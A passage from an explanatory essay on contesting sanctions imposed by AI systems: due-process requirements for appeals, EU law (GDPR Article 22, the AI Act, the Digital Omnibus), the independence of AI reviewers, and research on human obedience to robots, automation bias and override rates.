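But human judges are often in no realistic danger of standing trial for the offences they judge either. A well-paid judge is very unlikely to be tried for stealing nappies, and no adult judge will ever again be a defendant in a juvenile court. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that legal liability is what counts, however unlikely a trial is. This reply deals with the nappies example but not the juvenile court. It also weakens their argument, because a judge who can't imagine being in the defendant's place may feel no more sympathy than a machine would.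 Role-reversibility seems a better argument for juries, whose members come from many walks of life, than for professional judges.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way, so it may be necessary for human judges but not for AI. One such end could be discouraging judges from adopting harsh standards that will never apply to them. An AI has no comfortable life to protect, so the people who set its standards need to be exposed to its judgments instead. Legislators already drive past the same speed cameras as everyone else. A university could run its lecturers' papers through the detector it uses on students' essays.

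Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility also makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. The claim that it can't be automated is almost true by definition if mercy means sparing someone because you might have done the same in their place. But if mercy means a lighter sentence for someone who acted in desperation, software could provide it, and might do so more evenly than judges who feel most sympathy for people like themselves.

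### From spam limits to criminal convictions

If these arguments hold, they mainly restrict sanctions that carry moral condemnation. Four cases show how much difference this makes:

| Case | What it implies about the person | What the AI could decide | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam limit | Sent too many messages | The whole case | Fix mistakes |
| Parking fine | Parked in the wrong place | The breach and a fixed fine | Hear disputes |
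| Finding of academic dishonesty | Deceived their teachers | Which essays need a closer look | Weigh the evidence and make the finding |
| Criminal conviction | Committed a wrong that the public condemns | Nothing about guilt or sentence, though it could help search the evidence | Decide both, as judge or jury |

An email provider that stops someone from sending more than 500 messages an hour is correcting them, and a blameless user can hit the limit by inviting people to a wedding. *Punishment* cites most parking violations as conduct that American society discourages without really blaming anyone. A university's finding that a student was dishonest is different because it marks her as untrustworthy to future employers. If the university only doubts that an essay shows what she can do, it could ask her to write another under supervision, without judging her honesty.

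A sanction's official name is a poor guide to whether it condemns the person. Closing an account for breaking Meta's terms sounds contractual, but when the alleged violation is child sexual exploitation, the accusation is more damaging than many criminal convictions. Michigan's MiDAS system combined two very different claims. One was that a person had received too much in benefits, which software can often calculate correctly if it has the right records. The other was that the person had committed fraud, which means they intended to deceive the state.

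A sanction can do serious harm even when nobody blames the person sanctioned. A driver who permanently loses an Uber account over low ratings may lose most of their income, whether or not anyone thinks they did wrong. Without blame, the case for having a human decide has to rest on the size of the loss.

Principals could also avoid the argument by dropping the accusation and keeping the sanction. A platform might close an account because of a "risk score" and insist that it isn't punishing anyone. This turns Strawson's objective attitude into a policy, and the user may be worse off, because someone accused of fraud can at least deny it. Hegel thought that punishment honours criminals by treating them as rational beings, but closing an account over a risk score doesn't treat the user that way.

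## What makes an appeal against an AI decision effective?

An appeal form is of little use to someone who loses an account over an unexplained risk score, because they have no accusation to answer. The US Supreme Court set out much of what a fair hearing needs in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New Yorkers who had lost their welfare payments. According to *Constituting Security and Fairness*, the court required notice, an opportunity to respond, and an impartial decision-maker who rules only on the record and gives reasons. People who appeal against a decision made by software also need to see the rule and the evidence, and to get a timely answer that repairs the damage.

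### One appeal from start to finish

Suppose Lena restores old bicycles and sells them on an online marketplace. The marketplace's software reads the frame number in one of her photographs, finds it on a police list of stolen bicycles, and suspends her account. But the software has mistaken a 3 for an 8. A good appeal would have eight parts:

1. Notice. The marketplace immediately tells Lena that software has suspended her account, and how to appeal.
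2. The rule. It quotes the rule against selling stolen goods.
3. The evidence. It shows her the photograph, the number the software read and the entry on the police list.
4. Reasons. It explains that it suspended her because the two numbers matched.
5. A chance to answer. Lena sends a clearer photograph and her receipt for the bicycle.
6. An independent decider. Someone outside the team that runs the software compares the photographs, and has the power to lift the suspension.
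7. A time limit. The decision comes within three days.
8. Repair. The marketplace reopens the account, deletes the violation from her record, pays for her lost sales and corrects the way its software reads worn numbers.

Take away any one of these and the appeal may fail, even if the other seven work perfectly.

| Missing part | What happens to Lena |
|---|---|
| Notice | She thinks business is slow and misses the deadline to appeal |
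| The rule | She defends her prices, which nobody has questioned |
| The evidence | She can't see the misread digit |
| Reasons | She gets a folder of photographs and lists and has to guess which item matters |
| A chance to answer | The reviewer sees only the photograph that misled the software |
| An independent decider | The software's own developers trust its reading, or a support worker agrees with her but can't reopen the account |
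| A time limit | She wins in October, after the cycling season |
| Repair | Her account reopens, but the violation still counts towards her next penalty |

Some of these gaps have already appeared in practice. Michigan failed to notify many of the people it accused of fraud, Valve keeps its evidence secret, and platforms in Europe can ignore independent bodies' rulings against them.

### Reasons without evidence

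If the marketplace tells Lena only that her frame number matches a stolen bicycle, she has an explanation but can't check it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that most rules on automated decisions require only this kind of explanation. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over such decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, claimants with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11 cases, while those with at least some access won 101 of 109.

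Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which disputes people bring, so it doesn't show that access helps claimants win. The coding may also exaggerate the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people with such claims probably have stronger cases anyway. In six cases against platforms, claimants had full access and still lost because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability.

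The marketplace might instead give Lena a counterfactual explanation: with ten more good reviews, she wouldn't have been suspended. That could be true, but she wouldn't learn about the misread digit. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which helps people get a better decision next time, from contesting a decision already made. Advice about reviews offers recourse and assumes the suspension was right.

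Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own changes. Lena could enter the correct frame number and see the match disappear. The limit matters because a thief could use the same tool to learn what the software misses.

A reviewer also has to ask whether the person actually broke the rules. Suppose the marketplace suspends anyone who is more than 95 per cent likely to be selling stolen goods. Even if its estimates are accurate, a few of the people it suspends will be innocent. A reviewer who asks only whether the software worked properly will reject all their appeals.

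*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that should, by decision-makers' own standards, lead them to reverse a decision. The system may have used wrong information, such as an incorrect frame number for Lena's bicycle. It may have left out information that outweighs the rest, such as a police letter confirming that the bicycle is hers. Or other models with just as much evidence in their favour may give a different result.

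### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

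Lena's marketplace would probably rely on its contract with her. She could then demand a human reviewer, but Article 22 doesn't require that reviewer to be independent, and the suspension can continue in the meantime. The GDPR normally gives organisations a month to respond to such a request, or up to three months if it is complex.

The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as a decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. SCHUFA wouldn't reveal how it weighted the information behind the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, and the bank couldn't have explained it because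 it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The same reasoning might apply to a company that sells universities scores for how likely a student is to have cheated. If lecturers nearly always fail students with high scores, the company may be making automated decisions even though a lecturer signs the form. The ruling doesn't settle how much the lecturer would have to rely on the score for this to be the case.

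In February 2025, the court ruled on explanations. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the agency claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

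The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much the result would have changed with different data. This is a counterfactual explanation, so it can fail to reveal the kind of error that led to Lena losing her account. But the GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their data, and someone who has both the explanation and the data is much more likely to notice a wrong entry.

### What the AI Act adds

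Two relevant articles of the EU's AI Act cover high-risk uses such as monitoring exams, dismissing workers and withdrawing public benefits, but not a marketplace's use of AI to suspend sellers.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. This makes competent review possible, but it doesn't entitle a student or worker to request a review.

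Article 86 does give the person affected the right to ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it applies even if a human made the final decision. But it provides only an explanation, so a student who discovers an error must find another way to get the decision changed.

### What has changed by December 2026

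The EU has postponed Article 14. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for uses such as education and employment as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

Whether Article 86, the right to an explanation, already applies is less clear. It appears to, because it is in a later chapter than the postponed rules and the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that the right has no effect yet. The EU has also postponed the duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, so even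 if Article 86 applies, many people won't know that they have anything to ask about.

Article 22 of the GDPR hasn't changed, but it may. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate decisions needed for a contract even when a human could make them. It also proposed letting companies refuse a person's request for their data if the person is abusing the right to request it for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights as workers. A European Trade Union Institute study found that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

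EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The proposal is not yet law, and its final wording depends on negotiations with the European Parliament.

### Should everyone have a right to contest?

American proposals for regulating AI mostly rely on testing and auditing whole systems. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, including those of private companies, and that this right would fit the long American tradition of due process.

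Existing rights to contest differ in how precisely the law sets out the steps and in whether it also gives the person a substantive right to a certain result. The GDPR mentions a right to contest but doesn't describe the procedure or the grounds for winning. The Fair Credit Billing Act, an American law on disputed credit card charges, sets deadlines for the customer and the card company and specifies which billing errors the company must correct. Lena would be better off with a law like the Fair Credit Billing Act, because a marketplace could comply with one like the GDPR by having a human read her message and change nothing.

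*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues against a general right to have a human decide or review a case. Huq uses the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because of a mistaken automated background check. A conscientious official found the error. Huq points out that people the system had rejected correctly would also appeal, and he doubts that reviewers can reliably tell them from people like Taylor. Wealth and education may also influence who appeals.

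An appeal system could make things worse. Suppose software suspends 1,000 sellers, 50 of them innocent. Forty of the innocent sellers and 200 of the guilty ones appeal, and reviewers reinstate 36 of the innocent. If the reviewers also reinstate more than 36 of the guilty, the appeals add more wrong decisions than they correct.

| | No appeals | Careful reviewers | Lenient reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
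| Innocent sellers still suspended | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Guilty sellers reinstated | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Total errors | 50 | 34 | 64 |

Careful reviewers, who reinstate one in ten of the guilty sellers who appeal, reduce the number of errors, but lenient reviewers, who reinstate one in four, increase it. Huq thinks such an increase is a real danger. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

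Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This would require governments to use systems that meet accepted standards of performance and aren't based on flawed data. Auditors would look for errors that affect many people. If the software often misread worn frame numbers, fixing it would help every seller, including those who never appeal. Huq also thinks some people may find a machine less humiliating than an official who looks down on them.

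This is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, since Robodebt's victims could win their own cases while the scheme continued. It is a weaker argument against giving Lena an appeal, because counting total errors treats reinstating a guilty seller as equal to suspending an innocent one. If a wrongful suspension is twice as bad, even the lenient reviewers do more good than harm (a score of 78 against 100).

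Huq also argues that new facts often don't matter, because many rules specify exactly which facts count. A driver's good reason for speeding is irrelevant if the rule depends only on speed. Lena, though, accepts the rule and says the software got the relevant fact wrong. A well-calibrated system can still misread her frame number, and she may be the only person with a reason to check it again.

Most of Huq's examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, while sanctions usually depend on what someone has already done. Huq accepts that this difference matters, because punishing people on statistical evidence is a poor deterrent. If a student's writing style would get her accused of using AI whether or not she used it, she has less reason to write the essay herself. Huq also thinks machines shouldn't make decisions with a moral component, which would rule out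 many sanctions that condemn people.

Individual appeals and audits can support each other. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. If the register showed that 30 sellers had won appeals because of worn frame numbers, an auditor would know to check how the system handles worn numbers.

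### Could an AI hear the appeal?

A second AI could decide Lena's appeal in seconds, but in the EU, the Digital Services Act doesn't allow it to make the final decision. Outside the EU, how effective the appeal is depends largely on whether the second AI is independent of the first.

If a second AI system reviews the appeal, buying it from a different supplier does little to ensure that its judgment is independent. Both systems may have learned from the same data or run on the same underlying language model. If both receive the same blurred photograph, both may read a 3 as an 8.

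Suppose one AI system makes the initial decision and another hears the appeal, and each wrongly rules against 1 per cent of honest sellers. If their errors are unrelated, one honest seller in 10,000 will lose at both stages. If the second system repeats 60 per cent of the first one's errors, 60 in 10,000 will lose at both. Ordinary accuracy scores would be the same in both cases, because each system is still wrong about 1 per cent of honest sellers.

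To measure the second system's independence from the first, evaluators would have to collect cases in which a thorough human investigation had found the first system wrong, mix them with correctly decided cases, and give them all to the second system without the first verdict. They would then count how often it made the same mistake. They would have to repeat the test whenever either system changed, and check separately that the second system didn't reinstate everyone.

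Disagreement can be useful even between imperfect systems. Freiesleben and colleagues treat a conflict between equally well-supported models as a reason in itself to reverse a decision. But the organisation should choose the models before it sees the case, because with enough models to choose from, Lena and the marketplace could probably each find one that supports their side.

The appeal system also has to be independent of the marketplace. *Due Process, Free Expression, and the Administrative State* calls a neutral adjudicator by far the most important requirement of fair procedure, because a biased one can ignore all the other protections. If the marketplace can retrain the appeal model whenever the model reinstates too many sellers, the adjudicator isn't neutral. An outside body would have to choose the model, control its updates and keep the test cases secret, and the marketplace would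 have to carry out the model's decisions.

A more modest arrangement would let the AI grant appeals but not refuse them. It could reinstate Lena as soon as she sent a clear photograph, and pass doubtful cases to a person. Thieves would try to fool it with forged receipts, so staff would still need to check a sample of the sellers it reinstated.

### Sanction first or review first?

In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stopped someone's welfare, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for one. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need.

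Two of the schemes that Kaminski and Urban studied differ on whether a disputed decision takes effect before the dispute is settled. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, customers can withhold a disputed amount while the card company investigates, which is fairly safe because the company can collect the money later. Under American copyright law, a platform that wants protection from liability must promptly remove material after a valid complaint. If the user objects, the platform restores it after 10 to 14 working days unless the person who complained goes to court. That protects copyright owners, but a false complaint can keep a video about an election offline until after the vote.

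A rough calculation can help decide whether to impose a sanction before hearing the appeal. Let *p* be the chance that the person is guilty, *H* the daily harm a guilty person would do to others if left alone, and *S* the daily harm the sanction would do to an innocent person. Imposing the sanction first does less harm than waiting if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*.

Suppose 95 per cent of the sellers a marketplace suspends are guilty, each guilty seller would cost buyers €200 a day, and a suspension costs an innocent seller €100 a day. Suspending sellers before hearing their appeals then prevents an average of €190 of harm per seller per day and causes €5. A student whom software suspects of cheating would usually cause almost no harm while an appeal is heard, even if guilty, so the university should wait.

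If the daily harms stay the same, the length of the review doesn't affect whether a marketplace should suspend sellers before reviewing their cases, but it does affect how much innocent sellers lose. If 50 of 1,000 suspended sellers are innocent and each loses €100 a day, a three-day review costs them €15,000 and a 60-day review costs them €300,000. A marketplace that suspends first therefore has a stronger duty to review quickly. It should also compensate the innocent sellers, who otherwise bear the whole cost of protecting its buyers.

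If an appeal pauses the sanction, guilty people have a reason to appeal even when they expect to lose. A thief, for example, could keep selling stolen goods during a 60-day appeal. A fee would discourage such appeals, but it would also discourage innocent people who are short of money. Deciding appeals quickly is better because it leaves the thief little to gain.

The marketplace can often avoid the choice by restricting less. It could freeze the sale of the suspicious bicycle and let Lena sell the others, which would protect the bicycle's possible owner without closing Lena's business. That person should also have a part in the appeal, because Lena's receipt might be forged and they may have an old photograph that clearly shows the frame number.

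## When do people defer to an AI, and when should they?

An appeal helps Lena only if she suspects that the software is wrong and the reviewer is willing to overrule it. Deference can get in the way of both, and it takes different forms depending on who defers:

- A subject obeys the system, or accepts its penalty without disputing it.
- A reviewer accepts a flag without judging the case.
- An institution presumes that the system is right, so anyone who disagrees has to prove it wrong.

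Obedience matters more when a machine gives orders that people could ignore, such as telling workers to come down from the scaffolding, than when software enforces its own decisions. The anti-cheat system VAC, for example, keeps a banned player out of a game whether or not the player agrees with the ban.

### Obeying a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, tested whether people would keep doing a very dull job because a robot told them to. Participants at the University of Manitoba changed file names from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes. The researchers had told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. An actor in a lab coat supervised half the participants, and a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice supervised the other half. Anyone who tried to stop heard up to four increasingly firm prods, ending with "The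 experiment requires that you continue", and could leave if they still refused. Two of the researchers report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86 per cent of people supervised by the actor continued to the end, compared with 46 per cent of those supervised by the robot.

Many participants argued with the robot or proposed compromises, and some carried on even though they thought it might be broken. They may have been obeying the scientists who had put it there. A hidden person controlled the robot, and a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* suggests that people may shift authority from a robot to a human. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, ran further experiments in which about half the participants continued for a robot. They found no effect of the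 robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and thought its perceived status might matter more. If so, people may defer to a suspension notice mostly because of the company's name at the top.

People may also obey a robot without working very hard for it. In a Polish version of the file task, 63 per cent obeyed a robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human, but renaming a file took an average of 82 seconds under the robot and 23 under the human, according to SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*. Researchers at the same university also repeated Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which an authority figure orders people to give someone what they believe are electric shocks. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 90 per cent pressed all ten buttons, whether a robot or a professor gave the orders. With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily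 have missed a real difference.

Jois and Wagner (2021) studied sanctions rather than orders in *What Happens When Robots Punish?*. Forty people wore a plywood exoskeleton while they sorted coloured chips against the clock for a $3 bonus. After each mistake they had to stop for ten seconds, and in some rounds the exoskeleton also locked their arms. People complied fully in 30 of 40 rounds when a human imposed the punishments, but in only 21 of 40 when a robot did.

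The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Each person played two rounds, so the 80 rounds gave fewer than 80 independent results. Some participants also mistook the spoken punishment for a warning. Still, the result fits the idea that people follow a machine's instructions more readily than they accept its right to punish them.

### Following a robot through smoke

People can also obey a machine because they trust its judgment over their own. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a study in which a robot led volunteers to a meeting room, sometimes after taking them into the wrong room and moving in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although the volunteers had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

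All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it get lost. The researchers tried other kinds of failure on another 16 volunteers. People began to doubt the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* points out that the volunteers may have guessed that they were safe, or thought that the experiment required them to follow the robot. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. The study is therefore weak evidence that people trust robots in general, but better evidence that people who have to decide quickly may still follow a machine with a bad record.

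### Automation bias

Someone reviewing an AI's output usually has more time than someone escaping a smoke-filled building, but is at risk of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the two kinds of error that result commission and omission. A lecturer makes an error of commission by failing an honest student because the software wrongly flagged them, and an error of omission by missing a cheat because the software raised no flag.

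Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
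|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. The doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's advice. According to a newsletter by Patel, those who received advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent, while those who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better with none.

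A study of teachers comes closest to the work of reviewing sanctions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either an AI or a person, and let them revise it. In the example Silicon Canals describes, the work deserved eight points but had received five, and the teachers had all the information they needed to work out the correct score.

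The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that teachers corrected overly harsh scores less fully when the scores were labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. The remaining gap between the teacher's mark and a fair one was 22 per cent larger with the AI label. For instance, if teachers left pupils one point short on average after correcting a colleague's score, they would leave them 1.22 points short after correcting an AI's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The effect is modest, but it disadvantages the pupils whom review is supposed to protect.

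Advice can also influence moral judgement. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave Russian participants moral dilemmas and had a supposed AI announce answers that went against common moral views. When the AI added a sentence or two of justification, it had much more influence, comparable to that of six people who all gave the same answer. The justifications came from a script, but a language model can write a justification for any verdict, so a reviewer who reads its reasons first may find a weak accusation of dishonesty persuasive.

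### Rejecting good advice

People also sometimes fail to defer to an AI when it is right. In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists got about a fifth of the mammograms wrong even when the suggestion on the screen was correct.

In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to a language model. The doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, and others may have asked the model poor questions. In a 2026 trial, doctors who worked with AI outperformed those who used conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they did not clearly beat the AI alone.

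False alarms are a common reason people ignore a system. School staff who have received hundreds of pointless alerts about homework may overlook the one about a suicidal pupil.

Letting a human overrule the machine does not always help the person being assessed. American judges often override risk scores that recommend release and detain the defendant. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence that judges are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

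### When the institution takes the machine's side

Even a sceptical reviewer can do little if the institution has already decided to trust the software. From 1999 the British Post Office used faulty accounting software called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the branch manager responsible, and courts convicted hundreds of managers of theft, fraud or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which a manager in a village shop could rarely get. Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024.

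Robodebt rested on a similar presumption, since it made people disprove their debts. The presumption affects reviewers too, because a clerk who sides with the person being judged contradicts the employer as well as the software.

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automation by requiring a human to oversee it. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

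Green argues that these policies have two flaws. One is that people can't do what the policies ask. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, like the ones the Amsterdam court found at Uber. Giving officials real discretion doesn't reliably help either. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. And none of the policies that require "meaningful" oversight define the term.

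The other flaw is that the promise of oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. If those courts had doubted that judges could spot a bad score, they would have had to ask whether the scores were good enough to use.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval. Green doesn't want to remove the reviewers and let algorithms decide.

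### The moral crumple zone

An institution can still use a nominal reviewer as somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though that person may have had little control over what went wrong.

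In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers. People struggle to watch a machine closely for hours when it almost never needs help.

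If a lecturer signs 200 misconduct reports based on an AI detector's flags and the detector turns out to be unreliable, the university can say that the lecturer made every decision, and the supplier can say that it only offered advice. Blaming the lecturer may not lead to better reviews. If the university punishes lecturers more often for clearing a cheat than for accusing an honest student, their safest choice is to accept every flag.

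### When review works

Green also cites evidence that human review can work. An evaluation of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Several of the other nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly.

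*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a hospital trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who didn't. The doctors who received it evidently weren't just copying the chatbot. But the notes would also have looked alike if those doctors had ignored it, so the trial doesn't show that they were good at catching its mistakes.

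Reviewers need enough time to investigate, and evidence that didn't come from the system. It also helps if they reach their own view before seeing the AI's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance unless they make its answer easy to check, as a plagiarism checker does by showing the copied passage.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the AI without being punished by their managers or given extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correct figure after rejecting one. An organisation can avoid making acceptance the easier choice by asking reviewers for a written reason whether they accept or reject a flag.

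Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect in that experiment. Participants' attitude to AI mattered more than anything else the researchers measured, and sceptics caught more errors. An organisation could therefore choose some sceptical reviewers, as long as it also checks that they aren't clearing guilty people.

### When deference is rational

Few people object when a court trusts a well-tested speed camera without asking a police officer to estimate the car's speed. Deferring to a system makes sense when it has a known record on similar cases, its errors are independent of the reviewer's, and the stakes allow for some mistakes.

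People deciding whether to defer to an AI should look at its record on cases similar to theirs. Suppose 95 per cent of a detector's flags are correct overall, but only 60 per cent are correct on essays by students writing in a second language. A lecturer who investigates flagged essays and judges 80 per cent of them correctly would do better to accept the flags on other students' essays, but to investigate those on second-language students' essays. Whether to defer also depends on the person's own ability. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists.

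Even a reviewer who should usually defer may have decisive information that the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that reliably predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The jammed conveyor belt at the warehouse is a similar case. But reviewers can come to see such exceptions where there are none, as judges may do when they detain people whom a risk score would release.

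A reviewer's agreement with an AI system is stronger evidence when the reviewer judges independently. Suppose the system is right in 95 per cent of cases and the reviewer in 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right in 76 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.80) and both wrong in 1 per cent (0.05 × 0.20). When they agree, they are right about 99 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the system is right about 83 per cent of the time. If the reviewer copies the system, they always agree, but they are right only 95 per cent of the time. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still add a lot, but only by judging independently.

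How sure anyone needs to be before imposing a sanction depends on the stakes. If punishing an innocent person is *c* times as bad as letting a guilty one go, a sanction is worth imposing only when the chance of guilt is above *c* / (*c* + 1). The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which, taken literally, sets *c* at 10 and the threshold at 91 per cent. If *c* is 100, which might suit expulsion from a university, the threshold is 99 per cent. A system whose flags are right 95 per cent of the time would meet Blackstone's standard but not the one for expulsion.

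Deference that is sensible for a reviewer can still be a problem for the institution. If 99 per cent of a system's flags are correct and the reviewer has two minutes for each, accepting them all is probably the best the reviewer can do, and seems justified under Raz's test of authority. But the institution's decisions are then in effect automated, even though a person signs them. The institution should tell the people affected, and protect them in another way, such as by thoroughly investigating a random sample of cases.

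### Why an override rate is not enough

Organisations that want to prove their reviewers are doing something often report how many flags they overturn. Suppose a system raises 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers each go through all of them:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer | Deferring reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags overturned | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong flags overturned | 90 | 10 | 0 |
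| Correct flags overturned | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 180 | 100 |

The careful and careless reviewers have the same override rate of 10 per cent. But the careless one, who overturns flags at random, leaves nine times as many errors as the careful one and does worse than the reviewer who overturns nothing.

An override rate also depends on how good the system is. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes reviewers who checked AI-made advertisements with the help of several AI judges. They rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation, which could mean the reviewers were stubborn or the judge was poor. They accepted 75 per cent of flags about product appearance, but only 46 per cent of such flags had been correct on a set of advertisements that people labelled without seeing the AI's findings. The higher acceptance rate may reflect deference, or it may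 be because the advertisements under review probably had more defects, which would make more of the flags correct.

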